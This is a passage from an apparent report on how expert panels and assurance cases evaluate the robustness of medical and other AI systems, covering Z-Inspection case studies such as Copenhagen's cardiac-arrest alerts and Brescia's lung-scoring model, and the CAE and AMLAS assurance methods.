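- A *true dilemma* is a conflict between duties or values that someone would ordinarily have reason to pursue together but cannot. Unconscious patients cannot agree to the use of their records for training. Leaving their records out would respect their autonomy, but the program would then learn least about some of the people who need it most.
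- A *dilemma in practice* exists only because of present technology, time or resources. The program may be less accurate for patients over 90 because the hospital has few records of them, and adjusting it in their favour may make it worse for everyone else. With more data, the hospital might not have to choose.
- A *false dilemma* has a further option that avoids the conflict. The hospital may think it must choose between giving nurses the program's advice and preserving their independent judgement. It could ask nurses to enter their own category before the program displays its proposal.

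The panel's recommendations depend on this classification. For a true dilemma, it advises the owner to acknowledge the conflict openly and justify the chosen trade-off. For a dilemma in practice, it may ask for more data, further validation of the model or a better way for users to report problems. For a false dilemma, it recommends the option that removes the conflict.

A wrong label can therefore mean that a test is skipped. If the panel treats the poor results for very old patients as a true dilemma, the hospital has to explain its choice but doesn't have to collect data or measure anything. Discussion is the procedure's only check on the labels.

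### Mapping issues to the seven requirements

The panel then translates its issues into a *closed vocabulary*, the four principles and seven requirements of the EU guidelines. In an assessment of a lung-imaging system, for example, one issue was low transparency, because it was difficult to trace the system's severity score back to the X-ray image. The panel mapped this issue to the requirements of transparency, human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. The translation helps a technical expert explain why a technical fault is also an ethical problem. A panel could instead use the principles of the OECD or UNESCO.

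The developers tried three levels of detail. The four principles were too coarse and the sub-requirements offered too many options, so they settled on the seven requirements. This is probably a sensible compromise for ethical discussion, but the four parts of Requirement 2 need different tests, and an engineer can't tell which to run if an issue is labelled only "technical robustness and safety".

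The labels also depend on who assigns them. The developers found that working groups placed similar issues under very different requirements. They regard this as a strength, since people with different backgrounds notice different sides of a problem. But a short list under Requirement 2 is therefore poor evidence of a robust system, because another group may have filed the same problems under fairness or transparency.

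### Merging 58 issues from 51 experts

Representatives of all the working groups meet as "mappers" to merge overlapping issues into a single list. They can do this by hand when there are fewer than about ten issues. In the lung-imaging assessment, 51 experts in six groups wrote 58 issues, 23 of which came from the 21-member technical group. Comparing every issue with every other would have meant 1,653 pairs, and participants said that no single person could keep track of everyone else's work. The team tried sorting the issues by requirement first, but that failed because the groups had labelled similar issues so differently.

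Vetter, Tithi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Sentence Embeddings and Semantic Similarity for Seeking Consensus*, describe the language-processing tool that the team built instead. A neural network converts the title and description of each issue into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool treats each list as an arrow in space and measures the angle θ between two arrows *a* and *b*:

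cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. The researchers used the embeddings to group the issues in two ways. First, they compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and looked for clusters, which gave 12 groups after some tuning. Second, they linked each issue to the one most similar to it and treated every connected set as a group, which gave 11 groups without tuning. With both methods, most groups contained issues from more than one working group, so the tool found overlaps between disciplines.

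The tool also made mistakes. It put two opposing issues together because they shared words: one expert had written that the system would be more transparent if others had access to it, and another had worried about data safety if engineers and other non-medical staff had access. It also grouped every issue that contained the word "score". In the actual assessment, the mappers used only the linked version, as a first sorting before they discussed the groups and reached a consensus. Vetter and colleagues judged the quality of the groups by reading them and had data from only one assessment, so nobody knows how well the tool would work elsewhere.

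Merging related issues can remove the detail that a tester needs most, as one group that appears in both versions shows. It combined concerns that the training data were unrepresentative, that nobody could tell whether demographic groups received unequal treatment, and that the developers had trained the model on particular devices and software, which made it less reliable in other settings. The last concern is about *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it meets in use. A robustness test should therefore use images from other machines, but mappers lose that detail if they merge the issue into a general statement about unrepresentative data.

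The merged issues then go into a ranking by their relevance to the context. This too is a matter of judgement.

### Recommendations and ethical maintenance

In the resolve phase, the panel turns its list of issues and tensions into recommendations for the owner. These can cover how the system should be used, how to address its risks, and how people can obtain redress. Some come from working group discussions. One ethics group, for example, considered how a hospital should weigh informed consent against the need to train an algorithm quickly in a pandemic, and recommended a policy to protect patients' rights under that pressure.

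The owner can ignore all of this advice, and the developers describe how to make owners act on it as an open area of practical research. A recommendation for more validation therefore improves the evidence about a system only if the owner pays for the work and someone looks at the result.

The panel may also recommend monitoring after release, known in Z-Inspection as "ethical maintenance". Many things can change, including the training data, the data the system receives in use, the hardware, the software libraries and the way people respond to the outputs. What counts as a correct answer can also change as knowledge in a field advances. Regular monitoring should at least keep the documentation up to date, which also helps when an organisation replaces the system or shuts it down.

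The idea is sound, but the instructions specify neither an interval between reviews nor a drop in performance that should trigger one. The method's developers consider it less suitable for continuous auditing, in which software checks a system almost in real time. Interoperable Europe lists frameworks for repeated audits under tight budgets among the initiative's future work, so for now each owner has to devise its own schedule.

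### Where robustness enters the procedure

Robustness can come up in the technical group's report, in the mapping and in the verification of claims. The developers suggest that technical experts ask whether the system uses state-of-the-art technology, whether its datasets are large and diverse enough, and whether its evaluation procedure is sound. The last question matters most for robustness, because a good expert will ask whether the evaluation included changed conditions. But an expert who takes "sound" to mean a well-run accuracy test on typical data could approve a system that nobody has tested under a disturbance. Westerlund lists robustness with quality and fairness as a concern about models, but does not give a test for it.

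At the mapping stage, the panel can only label a problem that somebody has already found. Verification requires evidence, which can come from tests but also from sources such as the design, the development process, earlier experience in the field, source code analysis, journal articles and clinical trials. No step requires the panel to run the system itself. If the members only read what the owner gives them, their assessment does not meet the requirement in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every audit have black-box access.

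The triage program shows how much the procedure can achieve. Suppose the nurse on the panel describes the slipping cuff. The technical group asks what the program does without a blood-pressure reading, and the hospital has no evidence to answer the question. The panel describes the issue in plain words, maps it to Requirement 2 and recommends further validation. The panel has identified the disturbance that was missing from the hospital's ALTAI answers. Defining the boundaries has also prompted the hospital to say what it is assessing, and the rule on claims has made it state the expected behaviour more precisely.

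The panel still has to decide how many records to use, which readings to delete, and how many of the sickest patients must stay in category 1. Z-Inspection does not specify a test, metric or threshold for these decisions. The developers say that a panel can help specify test cases during development, for example to check for certain biases, and can contribute to the acceptance test before deployment if the customer requires trustworthiness. A panel could write a full test specification at either stage, but it can complete all three phases without one. The NIST playbook covers limits better than Z-Inspection does, but disturbances less well, so a hospital could usefully combine the two.

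### The limits that the developers report

The developers acknowledge that panel members are volunteers and that past assessments did not have enough qualified people for code reviews, security reviews or red-team exercises. The volunteers' contributions also varied in quality and quantity. Neither the experts nor the initiative takes money from the organisations they assess, which protects their independence but leaves the panel without a budget for tests. A thorough search for weaknesses can take skilled people weeks, which is hard to ask of volunteers.

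The developers also acknowledge that owners may withhold information to avoid a bad result. The procedure depends on good faith at every stage, because the owner requests the assessment, answers the questions and carries out the advice. The developers found that owners were more willing to look beyond narrow compliance because the assessment was not binding, although an owner with something to hide can also take advantage of its voluntary nature.

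Z-Inspection has been described as the least rigid of the comparable frameworks. It has no explicit list of common pitfalls or required evidence, so a panel needs people who already know the process. Panels can adapt the process to each case, but two competent panels could both follow it correctly and demand quite different evidence about robustness. Many steps depend on the members' backgrounds and opinions, and the developers accept that a panel may wrongly dismiss information because of bias or missing knowledge. Earlier panels, for instance, had no specialists in human behaviour or interface design, although problems in those areas came up.

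Z-Inspection also does not cover lawfulness in detail, according to *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a paper on the design of a tool to predict type 2 diabetes from genetic data. That project considered legislation as well, such as Korea's AI Basic Act. Interoperable Europe reports that the method is hard to extend to large numbers of systems. The Z-Inspection initiative plans to speed up the process, make more use of language-processing tools, and provide guidance on when a full assessment is worth the effort.

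### The comparison with peer review

The developers reply that nobody should expect the panel to do everything. They compare its role to scientific peer review, in which outside experts analyse a piece of work and give non-binding advice, and they present the method as a complement to audits of legal compliance and technical robustness. On this view, the panel doesn't need to run its own stress tests, just as a peer reviewer doesn't need a laboratory. The initiative doesn't certify systems either. Its developers also point out that the process grew out of real assessments, and that they have published the procedure and detailed results for others to examine.

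Some outside accounts support parts of this reply. *Auditing of AI* (2024), an overview of a collection of research articles, describes the inclusion of experts from many backgrounds as a key feature of Z-Inspection. It adds that well-established standards for AI auditing had yet to emerge, so the developers had no such standard test to adopt. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) sees the method's strength in its "resistance to simplifications" and recommends it as groundwork for legal compliance. It also states that the process improved healthcare systems' alignment with ethical principles and increased stakeholders' trust, but it cites a 2022 publication by the method's developers, so this claim still lacks independent support.

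The panel's work is comparable to peer review, where reviewers seldom repeat an experiment and often help most by noticing that one is missing. A journal's editor, however, can refuse to publish until the researchers have done the experiment. Z-Inspection gives nobody that power, and it does not require the complementary technical audit before the assessment can finish. A hospital could receive the panel's report, decline to test how its program handles missing readings, and still truthfully say that the program had been through a Z-Inspection.

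## What expert panels found about robustness in real systems

Z-Inspection panels have assessed systems in hospitals, an emergency call centre and a Dutch province's nature reserves. The procedure doesn't require a panel to run tests. In the two most detailed published cases, the experts found weaknesses in robustness, but nearly all the measurements came from the systems' owners.

### Cardiac arrests on Copenhagen's emergency line

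When someone's heart stops outside hospital, a bystander who calls for help can start chest compressions if the dispatcher recognises the arrest and explains what to do. Every minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%. Dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing about a quarter of these arrests, so a team led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg of the city's emergency medical services commissioned a start-up to build a program that analyses the calls. One model turns the speech into text, and another looks for patterns that suggest a cardiac arrest, such as a caller saying that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips. The program shows the dispatcher an alert when it detects a possible arrest, which the dispatcher may ignore, but it never indicates that there is no arrest.

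The program went into service in autumn 2020. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes its assessment by a panel of about 30 people. Much of the evidence came from two studies in which Blomberg's team used the same version of the model.

The first study ran the program on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The program recognised a larger share of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and it took a median of 44 seconds to do so, compared with their 54. In some calls it was minutes faster. It also raised more false alarms. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that were correct, was 20.9%, compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers' suspicions.

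The second study was a randomised trial of 5,242 calls, which began in September 2018 and ran for about 16 months. Dispatchers saw the program's alerts in only some calls, and those who saw one had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The program again recognised significantly more arrests than dispatchers did alone. But dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't.

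The first study tested the model alone, while the trial tested it together with the person who has to act on its advice. Anyone who had read only the first study would probably have expected the program to save lives. The emergency service started using the program before the trial's results were published.

Zicari and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disappointing result. Dispatchers may have distrusted alerts that came without an explanation, overlooked them on the screen, or grown tired of false ones. The panel did not test these hypotheses. The trial also did not measure whether more patients survived, because Blomberg's team estimated that this would have taken either several centres or about eight years.

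The trial also provides some evidence of robustness over time, although this was not its purpose. The developers had trained the model on calls from 2014 and nobody retrained it before the trial, yet its performance on live calls four to five years later was comparable to that in the first study. Callers' phones and dispatchers' habits had presumably changed by then, so the model doesn't seem to have been very sensitive to such gradual changes.

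### Why four alerts in five were false

A positive predictive value of 20.9% sounds like the result of a poor program, but it is mostly due to the rarity of cardiac arrests. Only 0.85% of the calls in the first study concerned one, so the odds that any given call did were about 1 to 117. An alert changes these odds as follows:

odds after an alert = odds before × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

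*Sensitivity* is the share of arrests that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other calls that do. *Specificity* is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. A positive predictive value of 20.9% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 3.8, so an alert multiplied the odds of an arrest by about 31. A dispatcher's own suspicion multiplied the odds by about 58.

The same figures limit how high the false-alarm rate could have been. If the program had caught all 918 arrests, a predictive value of 20.9% would mean about 3,470 false alerts among the other 107,689 calls, or 3.2%. If it caught fewer arrests, it must also have raised fewer false alerts. Its specificity was therefore at least 96.8%, and the same calculation gives at least 98.3% for the dispatchers. Both rarely mistook an ordinary call for an arrest, but ordinary calls were so common that false alerts still outnumbered correct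 ones.

If one call in ten concerned a cardiac arrest, the program would be right in more than three quarters of its alerts, with the same error rates. An acceptance criterion such as "at least 20% of alerts must be correct" therefore makes sense only if it states the share of calls that concern arrests. Otherwise, a developer could easily meet it by testing on a collection with an unusually large share of arrests. The possible alert fatigue would result from the program's low predictive value. Zicari and colleagues mistakenly attribute it to "low sensitivity", although high sensitivity was the program's main strength.

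Blomberg's team chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cardiac arrests. A missed arrest is usually fatal, whereas a healthy person who receives chest compressions will probably react before the compressions do much harm. But false alarms also send ambulances to people who don't need them, which can delay help for others. The panel found no justification for the balance the team had chosen and asked for a firm decision on thresholds. It proposed that the program's sensitivity be no lower than the dispatchers', which is a usable acceptance criterion, but it set no limit on false alarms.

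### What the Copenhagen panel could check

Blomberg's team gave the panel an anonymised dataset from the trial. It included the length of the calls, the age and sex of the callers, when the dispatcher and the program recognised a cardiac arrest, and whether one had occurred. The panel reproduced the trial's findings from these data, which makes a mistake in the published analysis less likely.

The panel could not evaluate the model independently, because the model belonged to the start-up company and the recordings contained personal data. The panel had also excluded the company from the assessment as an outside vendor and had not signed a non-disclosure agreement with it. The panel could study the program's past outputs but could not choose the inputs, so it had less than black-box access.

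The panel therefore had an incomplete picture of the technology. It recommended that the program explain its alerts, and suggested that the explanations might refer to the caller's tone of voice or to breathing sounds, but the version in service used only the words. An earlier version had also used the sound of the gasping breaths that often accompany a cardiac arrest, but passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor had set off many false alarms. The developers therefore made the model ignore background sounds, giving up a useful signal and some accuracy in exchange for robustness to harmless noise.

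### Missed arrests among unusual calls

In one of the workshops, the panel learned that the program missed more arrests when the caller spoke no Danish or had a strong dialect. It also missed more when the caller was not with the patient, such as when they were in another room or still driving there. Both are robustness failures because the program worked less well when the conditions of the call changed. A plausible cause of the language failures is that the speech model recognized only Danish words and searched for them even in English sentences. However, the program worked on many foreign-language calls, and nobody could explain why it failed on the others.

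The panel's final list contains ten issues, three of which it filed under Requirement 2:

- The program's errors, especially its false alarms, might harm patients (accuracy).
- The model might be vulnerable to cyberattacks (resilience to attack and security).
- It was unclear whether the program was a medical device and whether the authorities had assessed its safety sufficiently (general safety).

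The panel listed no issues under reliability. It put the language problem under diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, which is reasonable because people from ethnic minorities would receive worse help. But someone who reads Requirement 2 to find out when the program fails will not learn about these calls. The only hint is under cybersecurity, where the panel includes accents among the factors whose effect on the model's resistance to attack is hard to determine.

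The list doesn't include the failures with absent callers. None of the three issues under Requirement 2 describes them, and they may not have fit among the fairness issues because they don't disadvantage any obvious social group. A simple table of the conditions under which the program missed arrests would have included both problems.

To address the language problem, the panel recommended that the developers train the model on more representative calls, or that the service use it only for calls that resemble the training data and warn dispatchers about the rest. The second option would be quicker and could also cover absent callers, as long as someone defined which calls the model should not handle.

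The panel knew which disturbances to examine and proposed that the program should be at least as sensitive as the dispatchers, but these points appear in different parts of the paper and the panel did not combine them into a test. It could have done so by requiring this level of sensitivity separately for calls in other languages, calls in dialect and calls from people who were not with the patient.

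Zicari and colleagues left verifying claims for a later paper. They planned to use the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method together with ALTAI's web tool. Neither would by itself have measured how the program handles unusual calls.

### Lung damage on X-rays in Brescia

In March 2020, radiologists at a public hospital in Brescia, Italy, began to score the lung damage of COVID-19 patients on chest X-rays. They rated each of six lung zones from 0 to 3, and the total is called the Brixia score. Engineers and radiologists at the University of Brescia then developed BS-Net, a set of neural networks that estimates this score. The hospital has used it experimentally since December 2020. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) reports the assessment of BS-Net by the large panel that used a language-processing tool to sort its 58 issues.

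This panel had much better access than the one in Copenhagen because the developers had published the dataset and the model's design and weights. The dataset contains 4,703 X-rays from about one month of the first wave. The developers reserved about 450 of them for testing, and five radiologists agreed on a score for 150 of these. The developers kept all images of the same patient in the same part of the dataset. Some patients had an X-ray every day, so the model could otherwise have done well by recognising lungs it had seen in training. However, all the images came from one hospital, and over 90% came from devices made by only three manufacturers.

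Three independent radiologists on the panel considered the algorithm "a robust method" for estimating the severity of the disease, but found the score "not robust enough" to variation in how staff take the images. The first verdict seems to rest mainly on how accurately BS-Net finds the outline of the lungs. Only the second, which concerns changes in the input, is about robustness as defined in the first section. For example, if a patient breathes in less deeply, the score can change even though the disease has not. The technician's skill also affects the image and therefore the score. The radiologists therefore did not consider the score reliable for following a patient over time, particularly after intubation. They did not say by how many points it might change.

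The developers had prepared BS-Net for some of this variation. They trained it on copies of the images with altered geometry, brightness and contrast, and one of its networks rotates and resizes the lungs to a standard position. These measures should help with a crooked or overexposed image, but they can't correct for a shallow breath, which leaves less air in the lungs.

The technical experts also warned that manufacturers often update the software of X-ray machines, and that the hospital can't always control when. A new method of removing noise could change the images enough to make the model unreliable, so each update would call for a new validation. BS-Net has a monitoring system that tracks every prediction and raises an alarm if the scores look abnormal. This is useful, but the scores could change because of either new software or sicker patients. Someone would still have to compare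 the program's scores with those of radiologists to find out which.

A correct score is also hard to define. Two radiologists can rate the same image quite differently without either being clearly wrong, and only one radiologist scored each training image. A robustness test for BS-Net therefore needs a tolerance, such as a maximum difference from the consensus of several radiologists. The 150 images with a consensus score are the best available basis for such a test, but dividing them by type of machine or patient would leave few in each group.

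The panel's groups did not fully agree on how well BS-Net would work elsewhere. The technical group thought the first results on public datasets suggested that it generalised well, but wanted further evaluation. The radiologists considered the tests on external data inadequate and asked for images from several institutions and regions. Their standard is more appropriate for clinical use in other hospitals, which the developers were considering at the time.

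### The issues and recommendations from Brescia

Allahabadi and colleagues present five issues that the panel considered the most important. They filed three of them at least partly under Requirement 2:

- No clinical trial had shown that the system benefited patients and did them no harm.
- The score depended on image quality and the patient's momentary condition, and it was unclear whether doctors would learn that an image was unlike the training data.
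- The dataset was small and unrepresentative.

The other two issues were the protection of patients' data and the risk that the program's score would influence radiologists before they formed their own opinion. The panel filed the dataset issue under both fairness and Requirement 2, which is better than the solution in Copenhagen because a reader will find the problem under either heading.

In several of its ten recommendations, the panel asked for more testing or for test results. It wanted a service that lets outsiders test the model on their own data, an external audit of the published model, and a trial comparing the system alone, a radiologist alone and the two together. It also asked the hospital to publish the results of trials already under way. The panel left the testing to others, although it had a large technical group and anyone could download the model. Even a simple comparison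 of the errors on each manufacturer's images would have shown whether the concern about devices was justified.

The proposed trial has two different acceptance criteria. According to the description of the issue, the benefit is proven if the radiologist and the system together do better than the system alone, but the recommendation requires them to do better than the radiologist alone. The second criterion is the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to introduce the system, because the alternative is radiologists working without it. The Copenhagen trial made this kind of comparison, and the program did not pass.

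Allahabadi and colleagues also discuss what kind of radiologist BS-Net should be compared with. Because the system was meant to help exhausted staff in an overcrowded hospital, they argue that it need not match a rested expert, and that "better than average" could already be a significant improvement. This argument is sensible, but it makes the standard depend on the emergency. The extreme overload of the first wave did not return to Brescia, and the hospital stopped requiring the score. A system that was good enough for March 2020 might not be worth using in a quieter year.

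Some dangers would remain even if the score were perfectly robust. A collapsed lung needs urgent treatment but does not raise the Brixia score, so a low number might reassure a busy doctor. The doctors on the panel noticed this danger, which an accuracy test would not have revealed, because they considered how a colleague would use the score.

The panel acknowledged that it knew little about how the hospital had used the system and had not investigated whether the system influenced the radiologists' decisions. No patients treated while the system was in use took part in the assessment. The panel left long-term monitoring to a second stage.

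### Heart risk, skin lesions and heather

Three other assessments are less informative about robustness. The developers of Z-Inspection first tried their process on a medical device that uses electrical signals from the heart to predict the risk of cardiovascular disease. The device already had a European CE mark in the lowest risk class. Zicari and colleagues say they developed the method on this case, but they report no robustness results from it.

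The Trustworthy AI Lab at Seoul National University, which works with the Z-Inspection initiative, summarises the other two. In one, a panel joined the designers of a tool that explains how neural networks classify images of skin lesions. The tool was at an early stage, so the panel looked for problems its future use might cause. A robustness test would have had to cover the explanations as well as the classifications, because a small change in a photograph might alter the reasons given for a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis itself.

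A panel assessed a program that maps heathland from satellite images for the Dutch province of Fryslân. The pilot ran from May 2022 to January 2023 and combined Z-Inspection with a fundamental rights assessment that the Dutch government recommends for public authorities. According to the Trustworthy AI Lab, the pilot's report concentrates on experiences and lessons from the process. The summary contains no results on how clouds, different seasons or a change of satellite affect the program, though these would be obvious disturbances to test.

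### A genetic risk score for diabetes in Korea

The most recent of these assessments examined XPRS, a tool from researchers at Seoul National University. A *polygenic risk score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate how likely someone is to develop a disease. XPRS breaks the score for type 2 diabetes down into the contributions of individual genes and variants, so that a doctor can explain to a patient where the risk comes from. An assessment therefore has to test both whether the score is accurate and whether people can understand the explanation, since either could fail without the other.

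*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* reports that the developers used data from large Korean and Japanese cohorts and checked the results on East Asian participants in the UK Biobank. This tested the results in a different country and health system, but provided little evidence about people of other ancestry. The panel's medical experts were also concerned that participants in such cohorts tend to have regular access to healthcare, so the tool might work less well for patients who don't. They recommended testing the tool on independent datasets and providing clear information about the groups for which the score is unreliable.

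The technical group wanted the tool to show its confidence in every prediction and to warn users when a person's data lie outside the range of the training data. If accuracy fell below a "medically acceptable threshold", the tool should notify doctors, developers and the authorities, and nobody should use it until the developers had fixed the problem. The group recognised that too many warnings would lead users to ignore them, as the dispatchers in Copenhagen may have done. It also pointed out that a strict threshold would interrupt care often, while a lenient one would expose patients to a deteriorating tool for longer.

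The group was asking for an acceptance criterion, but *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* acknowledges that the panel did not define the thresholds. This was reasonable because the accuracy the tool needs depends on its clinical purpose, which the medical group found was still unclear. A score that leads to advice about diet can be wrong more often than one that leads to medication. The panel could still have given the developers a target by proposing a threshold for each of these uses.

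The paper also mentions that polygenic risk scores can disagree about who belongs in the high-risk group, because the result depends on the choice of genetic studies, variants and statistical model. As a simple robustness test, the developers could calculate the diabetes score in several reasonable ways and count how many people change groups. The panel did not include such a test among its technical recommendations.

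The groups again filed issues inconsistently. The medical group placed the tool's limited validity across populations under fairness and transparency, while the ethics and law group filed a very similar issue under fairness and Requirement 2. The technical group, which had only two members, judged that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use. The researchers now plan to study whether the tool's explanations improve users' understanding and decisions, but this study will not test the robustness of the underlying score.

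### Missing stress tests in a Nordic headache model

Another recent assessment accompanied the development of a model that predicts whether a headache treatment will fail within three months. *Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Innovation* (Happonen, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa in Finland, summarises the results. Teams in Denmark and Norway used *federated learning*, in which each site trains a model on its own records and shares only the model's parameters. The data covered 106 patients from general practices in Denmark and 454 from specialist clinics in Norway.

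Each team tested its own model and the shared one on both countries' data. This tests the models under distribution shift, because patients who see a specialist are likely to differ from those a general practitioner treats. But the results can only be rough with so few patients.

The panel found that nobody had tested the system with rare events or with inputs designed to mislead it. It also warned that faulty or malicious data at one site could damage the model that both sites share. It recommended testing the system on artificial edge cases, measuring its response times, and running local pilots.

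### The cases compared

The table shows what evidence there was about changed conditions in each case, what the panel concluded, and what it left for later.

| System and date | Evidence about changed conditions | Panel's main conclusion about robustness | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk device, around 2019 | None in the summary | None in the summary | Not stated |
| Skin-lesion explanations, 2021 | None in the summary | None in the summary | Not stated |
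| Cardiac-arrest alerts, Copenhagen, 2021 | Owner's trial on calls four to five years newer than the training data; reports of more misses with other languages, dialects and absent callers | Works less well for callers unlike those in the training data | Verification of claims |
| Lung scores, Brescia, 2022 | Developers' first tests on public datasets | Score too sensitive to how staff take the image; too little variety in the data | External audit, clinical trial and monitoring |
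| Heather maps, Fryslân, 2022–2023 | None in the summary | None in the summary | Not stated |
| Headache treatment, Denmark and Norway, 2025–2026 | Developers' tests on each other's patients | No stress tests for rare or misleading inputs | Edge cases, response times and local pilots |
| Diabetes risk, Korea, 2026 | Developers' check on East Asian participants in the UK Biobank | Needs warnings for unfamiliar data and a minimum accuracy | Thresholds and a user study |

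In the four cases with robustness findings, the panels were good at identifying disturbances, including some that a general list would be unlikely to mention, such as a caller who is driving to the patient, a shallow breath or an update to an X-ray machine. They were less successful at turning this knowledge into tests with acceptance criteria. The Copenhagen panel proposed a usable criterion, the dispatchers' own sensitivity, but did not apply it to the unusual calls. The Korean panel called for thresholds but did not set them.

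The evidence also depended heavily on what the owners had already done. The Copenhagen panel could report that alerts did not help dispatchers because Blomberg's team had run an expensive trial. Without it, the panel would have had only the first study's favourable results and perhaps a suspicion that dispatchers would ignore the program. A panel's access to the system mattered less, since the Brescia panel could have downloaded the model but still relied mainly on existing results and expert judgement.

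### The claim of measurable improvement

Happonen's thesis also examines whether Z-Inspection is better than traditional ways of assessing AI. Happonen concludes that the headache project supports the hypothesis that the method brings "measurable improvements" in robustness, transparency and ethical compliance.

The project's findings do not justify this conclusion. They consist of problems and recommendations, and include no measurement of robustness before and after the assessment and no comparison with another method. Happonen also worked on the project for four months at Tampere University, which supplied part of the assessment team, so the thesis is not an independent evaluation. That is a reason to want an outside check on the general claim, though it doesn't make the findings about missing stress tests wrong.

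The thesis also includes expert interviews, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, generated the answers. Happonen explains that suitable experts were hard to find in the time available and suggests that a chatbot's insights might be as useful as theirs. Happonen used the answers mainly to develop a framework for project managers, and a chatbot may well be a helpful source of ideas for that purpose. The answers are not evidence that Z-Inspection works, because Copilot had not taken part in an assessment and had no experience of its results.

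To compare the methods fairly, researchers could give the same system to a Z-Inspection panel and to a team using another method, then count how many of the weaknesses each found were confirmed by later tests. To find out whether the advice makes systems more robust, developers could run the same tests before the assessment and after following the recommendations. In Copenhagen, for instance, they could measure the share of cardiac arrests the program misses among callers who speak no Danish, retrain it on more varied calls, and measure that share again on new recordings.

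## Assurance cases and assessment catalogues: tying claims to evidence

The Copenhagen panel planned to verify its claims with Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a method from safety engineering. Its users write down what they believe about a system, what evidence they have, and why that evidence is sufficient. The result is an *assurance case*, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. Regulations already require assurance cases for safety in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, uses the same format for ethical goals.

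### Claims, arguments and evidence

The safety consultancy Adelard developed the CAE notation. Its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that can be judged true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". An argument explains how the author supports the claim, for instance by considering each subsystem in turn. Evidence is a reference to something like a reliability report. Adelard lets authors leave out the argument when the link between claim and evidence is obvious.

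In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a stricter version. They want the sub-claims to imply the parent claim by logic alone, and they flag any step that falls short for special care. A logical step usually needs a *side-claim* stating the condition that makes it valid, for example that the sub-claims cover every part of the parent claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence is from what it means. They call "The program kept 993 of 1,000 patients in the right category" a measured claim. The useful claim is "The program copes with missing readings", and the author has to justify inferring it from the measured one. In robustness testing, this step is often the weakest, because the disturbance in the test is only a stand-in for the real one.

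### A small case for the triage program

Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections wants to claim that version 2.3 of its triage program works acceptably when a patient has no blood-pressure reading. It splits this top claim into three sub-claims and tests each one. The results in this example are invented.

| Sub-claim | Test result |
|---|---|
| The program keeps at least 99% of category 1 patients in category 1 | With the reading deleted from 1,000 past records, 993 stayed in category 1 |
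| It moves no more than 5% of other patients up to category 1 | With the reading deleted from 4,000 past records, 140 moved up (3.5%) |
| A missing reading reaches the program as a blank, and not as a zero or an old value | Staff disconnected the cuff 50 times, and the program received a blank each time |

The argument is that a missing reading can do harm in three ways: the program rates a very sick patient too low, it fills category 1 with people who can wait, or it receives a false value. The side-claim is that these are the only ways. The second sub-claim is needed because a program could satisfy the first by putting everybody in category 1.

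The first result looks strong. A program that misplaced 0.5% of such patients would pass a test that allows ten errors in 1,000 about 99% of the time, while one that misplaced 2% would pass about 1% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring the weight of evidence *E* for a claim *C* with a formula from the statistician I. J. Good:

weight = log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

If one of these programs represents the claim being true and the other represents it being false, a pass is about a hundred times more likely when the claim is true. The weight is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, or about 2.

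A nurse who reads the case might object that cuffs don't fail at random, because they slip off restless patients and often can't detect a pulse in patients with very low blood pressure. Every record in the test came from somebody whose cuff had worked, so the program may never have been tested on the patients who matter most. Safety engineers call such a doubt a *defeater*. If the nurse is right, a program that fails these patients would pass the test almost as often as one that handles them well, so the result carries almost no weight as evidence.

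*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes several ways to deal with a defeater: adding claims, adding evidence, or judging that the doubt does not apply. The hospital could look for category 1 patients whose cuff really failed. If it finds only 40, even a perfect score would prove little, because a program that misplaces 7% of such patients would still get all 40 right about one time in 18. The hospital might then decide that the nurse alone should rate any patient without a reading. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case complete only when its authors have refuted every defeater or openly listed it as a remaining risk.

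### AMLAS: from a hazard to a robustness requirement

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is the University of York's method for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template argument with their own evidence. The templates use another notation, in which goals, strategies and solutions correspond roughly to claims, arguments and evidence.

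The 2025 article by Paterson and colleagues follows a self-driving car's stop-sign detector through all six stages. The table traces one requirement from the hazard to the test.

| Step | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misses a stop sign and causes a collision |
| Safety requirement for the component | It detects any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
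| Performance requirement for the model | Mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90 |
| Robustness requirement for the model | The same score holds across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects hiding it |
| Verification | Test the model in increasing fog and record where the score falls below 0.90 |

In the first stage, *scoping*, safety engineers decide what the component must achieve as part of the car. They might start from the number of signs that a careful and competent driver misses in 1,000 miles, then account for how many signs the car will meet, how many frames the camera records of each, and how long the car needs to brake. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% of frames and errors in the sign's position to 1.2 metres.

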